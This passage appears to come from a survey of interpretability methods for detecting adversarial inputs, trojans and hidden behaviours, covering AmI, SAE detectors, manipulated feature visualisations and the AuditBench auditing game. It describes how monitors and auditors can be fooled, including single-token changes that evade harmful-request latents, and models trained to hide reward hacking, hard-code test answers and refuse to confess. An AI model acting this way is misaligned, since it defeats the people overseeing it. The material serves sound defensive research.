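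Under the superposition account, an attack could involve hundreds of features, each of which might have a clear name but contribute almost nothing. Removing any one of them would barely weaken the attack, and removing them all would destroy useful features. The engineer could instead identify a pair of classes or features whose directions overlap too much. The repair would then be to retrain the network with more dimensions or a different arrangement of features.

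## Detecting adversarial inputs, and inputs that deceive the features

An engineer who can't remove the weakness behind an attack may still be able to detect attacked inputs. Suppose someone alters a photograph of an actress so slightly that people see no difference, but a face-recognition network now identifies her as a different actor. Her eyes, nose and mouth have hardly changed, so the network must be relying on something else. A detector could check whether the network's features for these parts support the identification, and flag the photograph if they don't. This check can fail if an attacker also manipulates those features, which researchers have found ways to do.

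### AmI, a detector for face recognition

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector of this kind, called AmI, for the face-recognition network VGG-Face. They first looked for neurons tied to the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. For the nose, they did this:

1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses. In each layer, keep the neurons whose activations change by more than the layer's median change.
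2. Paste the original nose into photographs of other people. Keep the neurons whose activations stay close to those for the original photograph, again using the median as the limit.
3. Keep only the neurons that pass both tests. Repeat with ten photographs and take a majority vote.

A neuron that reacts to almost any change in the picture would pass the first test but fail the second, which changes the rest of the face. The procedure left fewer than 20 neurons per face part in any layer.

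AmI then makes a second version of the network that relies more on these neurons, without any further training. It raises each face-part neuron's activation $v$ to

$$v' = \epsilon v + \Big(1 - e^{-\frac{v - v_{\min}}{\beta\sigma}}\Big)v$$

where $v_{\min}$ and $\sigma$ are the minimum and standard deviation of the face-part neurons' activations in that layer. With the published settings, $\epsilon = 1.15$ and $\beta = 60$, an activation one standard deviation above the minimum grows by about 17%. AmI also weakens the other neurons if they are unusually active. Both versions of the network then identify the face, and AmI flags the photograph if they disagree.

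Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of attack, including patterned glasses and faint noise. It detected 94% of the attacked images on average and raised false alarms on 9.91% of ordinary photographs. Feature squeezing, an older detector that simplifies an image's colours and smooths it, detected 55% and raised false alarms on 23.3%.

Weakening the other neurons alone detected 89% of attacks, averaged over the reported results, while strengthening the face-part neurons alone detected 58%. When the researchers left out the nose neurons, detection hardly changed, but false alarms rose to 27.4%. The face-part neurons therefore seem to matter mainly for avoiding false alarms. AmI may detect attacks largely because many ways of disturbing the network would change a wrong answer produced by faint noise.

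### Carlini's attack

If AmI depends on wrong answers being fragile, an attacker can defeat it by making them less fragile. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, did this without designing the attack around AmI. He picked a wrong person at random and altered the photograph until the original network identified it as that person with high confidence. He then checked whether AmI's second network gave the same wrong answer, and if it didn't, he started again.

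This always worked, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the final images, so its detection rate was lower than its false-alarm rate. The changes were also very small, limited to about a third of the size most earlier work had allowed.

Carlini's 0% and Tao and colleagues' 94% can both be right. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would put that chance at about 2.7%, so AmI would have rejected about 97% of the attempts. But an attacker needs only one success, and someone with a copy of the system can make all the attempts in private. Carlini's result covers attackers who will accept any wrong identity. He did not test attackers who have to pass as one particular person and so can't switch to another target.

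### What retuning restored

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, concluded that AmI could still detect Carlini's attack with a different setting. Carlini's code used the default $\beta$ of 60. When they lowered it to 5, which strengthens the face-part neurons more, AmI flagged all four of the successful attacks they had reproduced.

Two of the three researchers, Ma and Ye, were more critical in a later paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025). They reported that with the default setting AmI detected only 19% and 40% of two kinds of patch attack, compared with the published 97% and 98%. They could match the published rates only by choosing a different $\beta$, between 8 and 19, for nearly every kind of attack. Defenders can't do this in practice because they don't know which attack to expect.

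Ma and Ye's counts also undermine the earlier success with $\beta = 5$. They ran AmI on 6,705 images that they had altered with the same type of attack. The original network still recognised 5,385 of these faces correctly, but AmI flagged 4,948 of those, which Ma and Ye count as false alarms. This isn't a normal false-alarm rate, because the images weren't ordinary photographs. But AmI flagged 93% of all 6,705 images, so it means little that it also flagged the three successful attacks they examined.

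### Attackers who know about the detector

In an adaptive attack on a detector, the attacker tries to fool the network and avoid being flagged at the same time. Suppose the detector gives each image a score $D$ and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The attacker can look for a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that minimises

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) + \lambda\max\big(0,\; D(x+\delta) - \tau\big)$$

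The loss $L$ falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer $y$. The other term is zero whenever the detector would accept the image, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Against AmI, the attacker could optimise one image to fool both versions of the network. Carlini expected this to be much more efficient than his repeated attempts.

If a detector was tested only on attacks designed without regard to it, its detection rate is weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker who knows about it. The detector can still be useful against people who reuse published attacks. Carlini urges researchers to find out why an attack failed before they credit the defence, because running an attack incorrectly can also make it fail.

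### Detectors built on SAE latents

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models. The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that describes images and answers questions about them. To find latents that respond to attacks, they gave each latent $i$ a score on each image:

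$$\text{score}_i(x) = \max_t z_{i,t}\cdot\log(1+n_i)$$

Here $z_{i,t}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on image token $t$, and $n_i$ is the number of image tokens on which the latent is active. SAEgis subtracts each latent's average score on clean images from its average on attacked ones and keeps the 256 latents with the largest differences. For a new image, it computes the average number of these latents active per token. It flags the image if this average is higher than for 98% of a set of clean images.

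The table compares SAEgis with two other detectors. The simple baseline checks whether the model's ordinary activations are closer to the average for clean images or for attacked ones. PIP prompts the model with an irrelevant question about the image and classifies the resulting attention patterns. SAEgis and the simple baseline each combine three layers. Precision is the share of flagged images that were attacked, recall is the share of attacked images that the detector flagged, and F1 combines the two.

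| Detector | F1, same kind of images | F1, new kind of images | Precision, new kind | Recall, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 98.0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 99.9 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 79.4 | 96.8 | 70.4 |
| SAEgis | 97.3 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 96.2 |

SAEgis was slightly worse than the baseline on familiar images, but much better when the researchers switched between everyday photographs and medical images. After the switch, the baseline still caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged many clean images. The researchers had set its threshold using the old kind of image, so resetting it on some clean images of the new kind might close much of the gap, though the paper doesn't test this.

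Half the test images were attacked, so the measured precision is higher than it would be in use. If 10 of 10,000 images were attacked, a detector that catches 97% of attacks with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise about 10 correct alarms and 200 false ones.

AmI checks whether recognisable parts of a face support the answer. SAEgis instead chooses latents by their activity on attacked images, so they don't need a known meaning. When the researchers chose latents using one attack and tested them on another, latents from the first layer of the vision network detected 91% of the attacks on one set of photographs, while latents from the layer that passes the image to the language model detected only 35%. This suggests that SAEgis partly recognises the fine texture of the noise, which an attacker might be able to smooth out. The paper reports no tests of attacks designed to evade SAEgis.

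### Detectors built on named concepts

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, stayed closer to AmI's original idea. They trained an added layer to judge from a network's activations which named concepts, such as a beard, are present in an image and where. Each concept gets a score between 0 and 1. They expected attacked images to give many concepts scores near 0.5, and measured this uncertainty with the entropy of the scores.

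On celebrity faces, the average entropy in one layer of a vision transformer was 0.223 for ordinary images and 0.379 for attacked ones. Entropy alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.974. Across two networks and two image collections, its AUC ranged from 0.869 to 0.974, and entropy beat all six older detectors in each case.

The ImageNet results fit the explanation less well. In the transformer's first layer, attacks lowered the average entropy from 0.225 to 0.171. In the ResNet-18 layer that Ding and colleagues used for detection, the average rose only from 0.185 to 0.186. A rise this small seems unlikely to give the reported AUC of 0.869 unless the entropy varies very little between images.

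They also tested only one attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step and is much weaker than attacks that take many steps. They report no adaptive attack, and neither do the researchers who made CLIP ignore written words.

The concept scores may be more useful for deciding what to repair. Ding and colleagues retrained one layer at a time on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and retraining tended to help most in the layers whose concept scores had changed most under attack. On celebrity faces, retraining the transformer's first layer raised accuracy on attacked images from 70.1% to 87.7%. Retraining all the layers raised it to 93.3%, so the scores mainly help an engineer who can't retrain the whole network.

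### Whether single-meaning features make networks more robust

If overlapping features make networks vulnerable, as the superposition account holds, networks whose features each have a single meaning should be harder to fool. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) claims that such features make models more robust, but it measures a different kind of robustness. In one experiment, the researchers gave some training images wrong labels and trained linear probes on either ordinary or SAE features.

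| Share of wrong labels, ImageNet-100 | Ordinary features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% |

SAE features helped a lot when most labels were wrong and slightly reduced accuracy when all were correct. The benefit may not extend to text, where Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from SAE latents with up to half the labels flipped. The paper's other comparisons involve further training on noisy labels or small amounts of data.

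None of this measures resistance to adversarial inputs. A probe that stays accurate despite wrong labels during training could still fail when someone makes a small change to an image's pixels. Testing the claim would require attacking two networks of similar accuracy, one with more single-meaning features than the other.

### Visualisations that show the wrong thing

An auditor who receives a network from someone else also faces the risk that the supplier has tampered with the explanations. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and passes through images that look nothing like photographs before it produces a finished picture. A supplier can change how a neuron responds to these intermediate images with little effect on how the network handles ordinary inputs.

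Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed how to use this to make a neuron's visualisation display a chosen image. Let $q$ be the current image in the optimisation and $q^t$ the image that the attacker wants the auditor to see. The attacker fine-tunes the network so that, everywhere between the usual starting point and $q^t$, the gradient of the neuron's activation is $\gamma(q^t - q)$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. A step of size $\varepsilon$ then gives

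$$q_{\text{new}} = q + \varepsilon\gamma(q^t - q) = (1-\varepsilon\gamma)\,q + \varepsilon\gamma\, q^t$$

Every step covers the same fraction of the remaining distance. With $\varepsilon\gamma = 0.1$, less than 1% of the distance is left after 50 steps.

The fine-tuning minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_P + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_M$$

$\mathcal{L}_M$ measures how far the gradients in this region are from the intended ones. $\mathcal{L}_P$ penalises any change in the activations of the chosen neuron and the rest of its layer on ordinary images. The proof that the optimisation ends at $q^t$ covers only the simplest form of feature visualisation, but the attack also worked against versions that randomly shift and rotate the image at each step.

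The attacker must be able to change the weights before the auditor gets the network, and must know roughly where the auditor's optimisation will start. The attacker also needs some ordinary images for $\mathcal{L}_P$, but 0.1% to 10% of a large collection was enough. A supplier could meet these conditions, but someone who can only send inputs to the finished network could not. The attack leaves the architecture unchanged, so inspecting the architecture won't reveal it.

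In a ResNet-50, the researchers made the neuron for "wolf spider" show parts of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the neuron still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. Larger networks were easier to manipulate without much loss of accuracy. In one comparison, the attack lowered accuracy by 51 points in the smallest network and about 2 points in the largest.

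Their most worrying example is a weapon detector built on CLIP, which they had trained to treat assault rifles as harmless. Before the attack, a visualisation of the assault-rifle feature clearly showed a rifle, so an auditor who saw that the feature pushed the answer towards "not a weapon" would have found the fault. After the attack, the visualisation showed a penguin, although the feature responded to rifles as reliably as before. The detector still classified every rifle as harmless, and it recognised 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%.

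Bareeva and colleagues recommend also looking at the real images that activate a feature most. The attack has to preserve the feature's behaviour on ordinary images, so these should still show what it responds to. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 images were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider neuron, about 72 were the same, but the most activating image was now a Dalmatian, which would have misled an auditor who looked only at that image.

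This remedy requires a collection that contains the relevant images. It also assumes that the attacker has tampered only with the visualisation, but the paper cites earlier work in which fine-tuning changed which real images activated a feature most. Testing the whole model on photographs of rifles would expose this particular fault without relying on any explanation, if the auditor thought to include them.

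### Latents that change when one word changes

An attacker may be able to change a model's features through the input alone, without access to the weights. Language models are safety-trained to refuse harmful requests, but some people word such requests so that the model complies anyway. A developer might monitor latents associated with harmful requests, but this works only if the latents stay active when the wording changes.

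*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily small changes to a text disturb sparse autoencoder latents in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. The researchers took texts of about 5 to 30 tokens and changed or added a single token, chosen to disturb the latents as much as possible. In Gemma-2-9B, only about 20–30% of the most active latents were still among the most active afterwards. Other single-token changes nearly doubled the overlap between a text's latents and those of an unrelated text. The researchers also managed to switch off about 90% of the individual latents they targeted.

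To check whether the model's own activations had changed as much, the researchers trained probes for broad properties, such as whether a request is harmful or a headline is about business. The probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the altered texts than on the originals, and usually much less. The researchers also read the model's summaries of some original and altered texts. The wording sometimes differed, but the summaries rarely mentioned the new token.

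Li and colleagues conclude that the latents are fragile while the model's understanding stays stable. The evidence for fragile latents is stronger than the evidence for stable understanding. A probe for "business news" can keep working while much else in the activations changes, and the summaries were similar but not identical. A one-token change can also alter the meaning of a five-token headline, and some latents should then change. Measuring how far the activations moved would help show how much of the instability comes from the SAE.

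Some of the instability appears even without an attacker. When the researchers replaced one word with a synonym, only 66–73% of the most active latents stayed the same. These replacements never switched any of the individually chosen latents on or off, but deliberate changes switched most of them off. A developer who tested a monitor only on reworded requests could therefore find it reliable even though an attacker could evade it by changing a single word.

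## Tests with planted faults and simple baselines

Neuhaus and colleagues found 322 harmful components in a robust ResNet-50, but nobody knows how many they missed, because there is no complete list of the network's faults. If researchers plant a fault in a model, they know the right answer in advance and can count how often a method leads people to it. Testing a very simple method on the same task then shows how much the more elaborate one adds.

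### Twelve trojans in a ResNet-50

A trojan is a fault that someone trains into a model on purpose, so that a chosen trigger produces a chosen wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it on ImageNet with a few altered examples. For each patch or style trojan, they altered one photograph in 3,000 and changed its label. For each natural-feature trojan, they changed only labels, such as by relabelling some photographs that contained a fork as "cicada". The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

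| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted anywhere in the photograph | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn with a certain texture | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that was already in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

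Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one class. For instance, a green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan" but should not change how it labels other objects. To train the network to follow this restriction, the researchers also added the star to photographs of other objects and left their labels unchanged.

### Heatmaps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues tested 16 ways of making heatmaps under favourable conditions, using photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They measured the correlation between each heatmap and the true position of the patch, averaged over 100 photographs. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network.

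Most of the 16 methods did not reliably beat the edge detector, either on the ResNet-50 or on an older network, VGG-19. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion suits this test because the trigger is a single compact patch. It is known to work less well on very small features, very large ones, and combinations of several.

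The correlation may be a slightly harsh measure, because a heatmap that marked only the emoji's eyes would score poorly even though it would show an engineer where to look. But the engineer's task would normally be harder, since a heatmap can't reveal a trigger that is missing from the available photographs.

### Images that reveal the trigger

Feature synthesis methods build an image that produces the wrong answer, so they don't need photographs of the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine of them, including feature visualisation, adversarial patches optimised pixel by pixel, patches made with an image generator, and SNAFUE, which looks for natural images that resemble such patches. For each trojan, they made 100 images with each method and kept the best ten.

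They then asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers. Each person saw the images from one method, or from all nine together, and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time, and *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives 49% as the best result from these tests. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the trigger, a score of 49% means they recognised it about 42% of the time, since $0.42 + 0.58/8 \approx 0.49$.

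The generator-based patches and SNAFUE were the best individual methods. Showing people the images from all nine methods did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each result for one method and one trojan comes from 100 answers and has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so a difference between two methods on one trojan is unlikely to be chance only if it is about 14 points or more. No method was generally successful at revealing the style trojans.

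Visualising neurons inside the network was less effective than visualising the output neuron for the wrong class. This matters because many methods for finding spurious cues begin by choosing a few important neurons. Casper and colleagues doubled each neuron's activation in the layer before the logits and kept the ten neurons that most raised the target class's logit on average. Singla and Feizi ranked neurons the same way in Salient ImageNet, but they averaged over images of the class, where a cue such as a bird feeder often appears. Casper and colleagues used ordinary test photographs, most of which would not contain the trigger. A neuron that responds mainly to the trigger would rarely be active on them, so the ranking could easily miss it. Casper and colleagues themselves suggest that several neurons together usually recognise a trigger, and that looking at many neurons brings in distracting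 features.

### Four secret trojans

In the 2024 competition, entrants tried to beat the 49% record and to identify four more natural-feature trojans whose triggers were secret. Yun and colleagues set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches. Finding the secret triggers was in one way harder than the survey, because entrants had no options to choose from.

| Method | Trigger for "lawn mower" | Trigger for "drum" | Trigger for "coho salmon" | Trigger for "punching bag" |
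|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and colleagues) | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, doesn't make images. It tests a long list of words. A trained linear layer $M$ turns CLIP's vector $t_c$ for a word $c$ into a direction in the classifier's activation space. If $h$ is the classifier's activation vector, the sensitivity of class $k$ to the word is

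$$s_k(c) = (M t_c)\cdot\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h}$$

Many words will score high because they are related to the class, such as "stick" for "drum". TextCAVs therefore ranks words by how much higher they score in the network with trojans than in an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. The word "carrot" should rank high because only the network with trojans associates it with drums.

Both entries that identified all four triggers used a clean network, a considerable advantage that an engineer would not have if the fault came from the original training data. Four trojans are also too few to rank the methods reliably.

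Some of SNAFUE's wrong guesses may be natural spurious cues that the network does use, which count as mistakes here because they weren't planted. Boxing gloves, for example, often appear near punching bags, so the classifier could well treat them as evidence for "punching bag".

### Cues that the user does not suspect

Relying on a hospital tag in an X-ray is a more ordinary fault than a trojan. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations reveal such a cue to someone who doesn't suspect it. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The models were trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds.

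They first checked that each network had learned its cue. They took images without the cue that the network did not assign to the chosen class, added the cue, and counted how many it now assigned to that class. A network counted as spurious if this share exceeded 85%, and as normal if it stayed below 10% for every class and every cue. They then compared explanations from the two kinds of network:

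- On images with the cue, they checked whether the spurious network's explanation pointed to the cue. This represents a user who already suspects it.
- On images without the cue, they checked whether the spurious network's explanations looked different from the normal network's. This represents a user who has no idea what to look for.
- On images with the cue, they also checked whether the normal network's explanation wrongly pointed to the cue, which would be a false alarm.

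When the user knew what to look for, heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names, was also less effective for the blur. No method reliably revealed a cue the user didn't suspect. Heatmaps also tended to raise false alarms. This fits with their difficulty in beating an edge detector, since a method that highlights conspicuous outlines will mark a tag whether or not the network uses it.

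The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Each participant saw either heatmaps, TCAV scores, the most influential training images or only the predictions. The researchers warned half the participants about possible spurious cues. Only TCAV helped people notice that a classifier relied on a spurious cue, and only when they had received the warning and the cue was visible.

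The comparison for unsuspected cues is strict, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray. In practice, the images an engineer examines may contain the cue. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the source tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed it in heatmaps without knowing about it beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues' results are a good reason to examine many training images, as SpRAy and Salient ImageNet do, instead of only a few test cases.

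Casper and colleagues cite *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022), which compared explanations from clean and altered networks and found that the explanation methods struggled to detect anomalous behaviour. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even when the user doesn't know the cue. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation.

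### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models as auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour and others try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (earning a high reward in unintended ways) and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, Taylor and colleagues found that talking to models was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

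Such games are a realistic test of what auditors can do, but a weak test of individual tools. They usually involve only one or a few models, teams combine several techniques, and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

AuditBench replaces the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the search can be repeated as often as needed. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include deferring to users even when they are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

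The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of each run, the auditor made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
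| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not need access to the model's activations. For the SAE tool, the researchers ran 50 general prompts through the model and listed the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model then removed the tokens at which these latents had no common theme. The tool helped little on any of the four types of model.

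The SAE tool did help in one case, a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool added. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the auditor to ask about AI policy. However, the researchers selected this example to show how a tool can help, and two of the best general tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

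In other cases the auditor saw a useful clue and didn't follow it up. One model hard-coded the expected answers to particular tests and presented the code as a complete solution. The SAE tool showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might do better with the same latents. Noisy tools can also mislead the auditor. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the auditor then spent its time investigating.

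The SAE tool probably had two other weaknesses. General prompts may not activate the latents for a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations. The tool also listed the most active latents, whereas OpenAI found its "toxic persona" latent by looking for latents whose activity had changed after the harmful training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an auditor compared activations before and after fine-tuning. This auditor identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than auditors that could only prompt the model.

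### Partly random sparse autoencoders

The AuditBench result is one of several disappointing ones. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. The same year, Wu and colleagues found in *AxBench* that simple methods steered language models better than SAEs did, although a later paper disputes this. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAE probes were no better on average than ordinary ones.

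One possible reason is that the latents are not really the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. If SAEs trained on real models behave similarly, they will often miss rare cues.

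The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and kept part of each SAE random. In one version, they fixed the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the latents' directions, at random values. In another, they fixed the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determine what the latents respond to. In a third, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

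The third version scored almost as well as a fully trained SAE on standard measures, with 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction and 0.88 against 0.90 for how accurately a latent's description predicts when it is active. It did as well or better on a test of editing facts, such as changing which country the model places Paris in without changing the language spoken there. Even when the directions were completely random, the best single latent could classify texts as accurately as the best latent of a trained SAE (0.70 for both at one setting), because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any property by chance.

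The third version is less random than it sounds. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Each latent could therefore move a long way towards a real feature. SAEs with completely random directions did clearly worse on reconstruction (0.58) and on editing facts (0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE).

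The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues present it that way. The result matters more for removing a cue by ablation than for labelling documents, as Jiang and colleagues did, because ablation works only if the latent matches something the model uses.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". No SAE design performed perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activations from only the first part of their dictionary, learned the best latents, although their reconstructions were poor. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, where the features were independent, Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs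 that did poorly. The best design may therefore depend on how a model's features are related, which nobody knows in advance.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

A latent can have the right direction and still be useless for detecting a feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then ablated each matching latent. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 latents never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them changed nothing, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE.

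Some of these failures come from features stored in opposite directions. Suppose feature A has direction $w$ and feature B has direction $-w$. A latent along $w$ matches both exactly if the sign is ignored, but it fires only for A, because the encoder sets negative values to zero, so ablating it won't remove B. Steering with a negative multiple of $w$ will still produce B, so a steering test alone would make the latent look like a good detector of B. An engineer who finds a latent by its direction should check that it fires on examples of the cue before relying on an ablation.

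A single independent researcher did this work, mostly on a very small network. In a published SAE for GPT-2, only 7 of 83 tested concepts had a closely matching latent, and one of those seven latents had no causal effect. Seven latents are too few to estimate how often a matching latent has no causal effect.

Lee and colleagues describe related problems with steering in larger models. An edit may work on some inputs and fail on similar ones, or change several behaviours at once. But they also cite a case where strengthening latents for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) improved a model's performance on examples that needed them.

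### Known faults and unknown faults

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons often test the wrong thing, because SAEs are meant to suggest faults nobody had thought of, not to detect known ones.

This is a good objection to judging SAEs by the probing results. Kantamneni and colleagues gave every method labelled data for a known question, so their accuracy figures don't measure discovery. Some discoveries also support the defenders. Jiang and colleagues used latents to notice "I hope it is correct" in Tulu-3's training data, which a language model missed when it read the same data. Kantamneni and colleagues also first found the punctuation cue and the incorrect grammar labels with latents.

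But simpler methods would probably have revealed the same faults, so these cases don't show that SAEs are better at finding unknown faults. AuditBench tests this more directly, because the auditor doesn't know which behaviour to look for, and the SAE tool added little there.

AuditBench tested only one way of using an SAE, with one auditor, so it doesn't rule out better results. The most promising use of SAEs is probably to compare a model with an earlier version of itself, as OpenAI did. Comparing models also worked well in Minder and colleagues' study and in the trojan competition, where the methods described didn't rely on SAE latents. Some of the success may therefore come from having a clean model to compare with. A fair test would compare an SAE with a simpler method on the same two models, with the same amount of auditor time for each.

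### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults are usually stronger and simpler than natural ones. For each natural-feature trojan, Casper and colleagues relabelled about one in 1,500 of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs. For the fork trojan, that would add roughly 870 photographs of forks to a "cicada" class of about 1,300, so about two in five of the training photographs in that class would contain a fork. Most of the fork photographs contained no cicada, so the network had to treat a fork alone as enough for the label "cicada". By contrast, feeders appear in only 15% of the hummingbird photographs, and those photographs nearly always show a hummingbird too.

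The way researchers plant a fault can also favour a particular tool. In AuditBench, continuing plain text with a helper model revealed more than 80% of the behaviours that came from training on documents, presumably because the model could reproduce parts of those documents. The gains were much smaller for models trained on conversations. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. A tool's average score therefore depends heavily on which kinds of planted fault the test includes.

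Sheshadri and colleagues add that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes only a small, recognisable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more widely spread and harder to find. Investigators would also have no clean version of the model for comparison.

A method that fails on strong, simple faults seems unlikely to do better on subtle ones. But some failures may come from the test itself, for example when people have to recognise elephant skin in an optimised image. Scoring can also give no credit for useful discoveries, because a model may have faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so an auditor could report a real problem and still fail.
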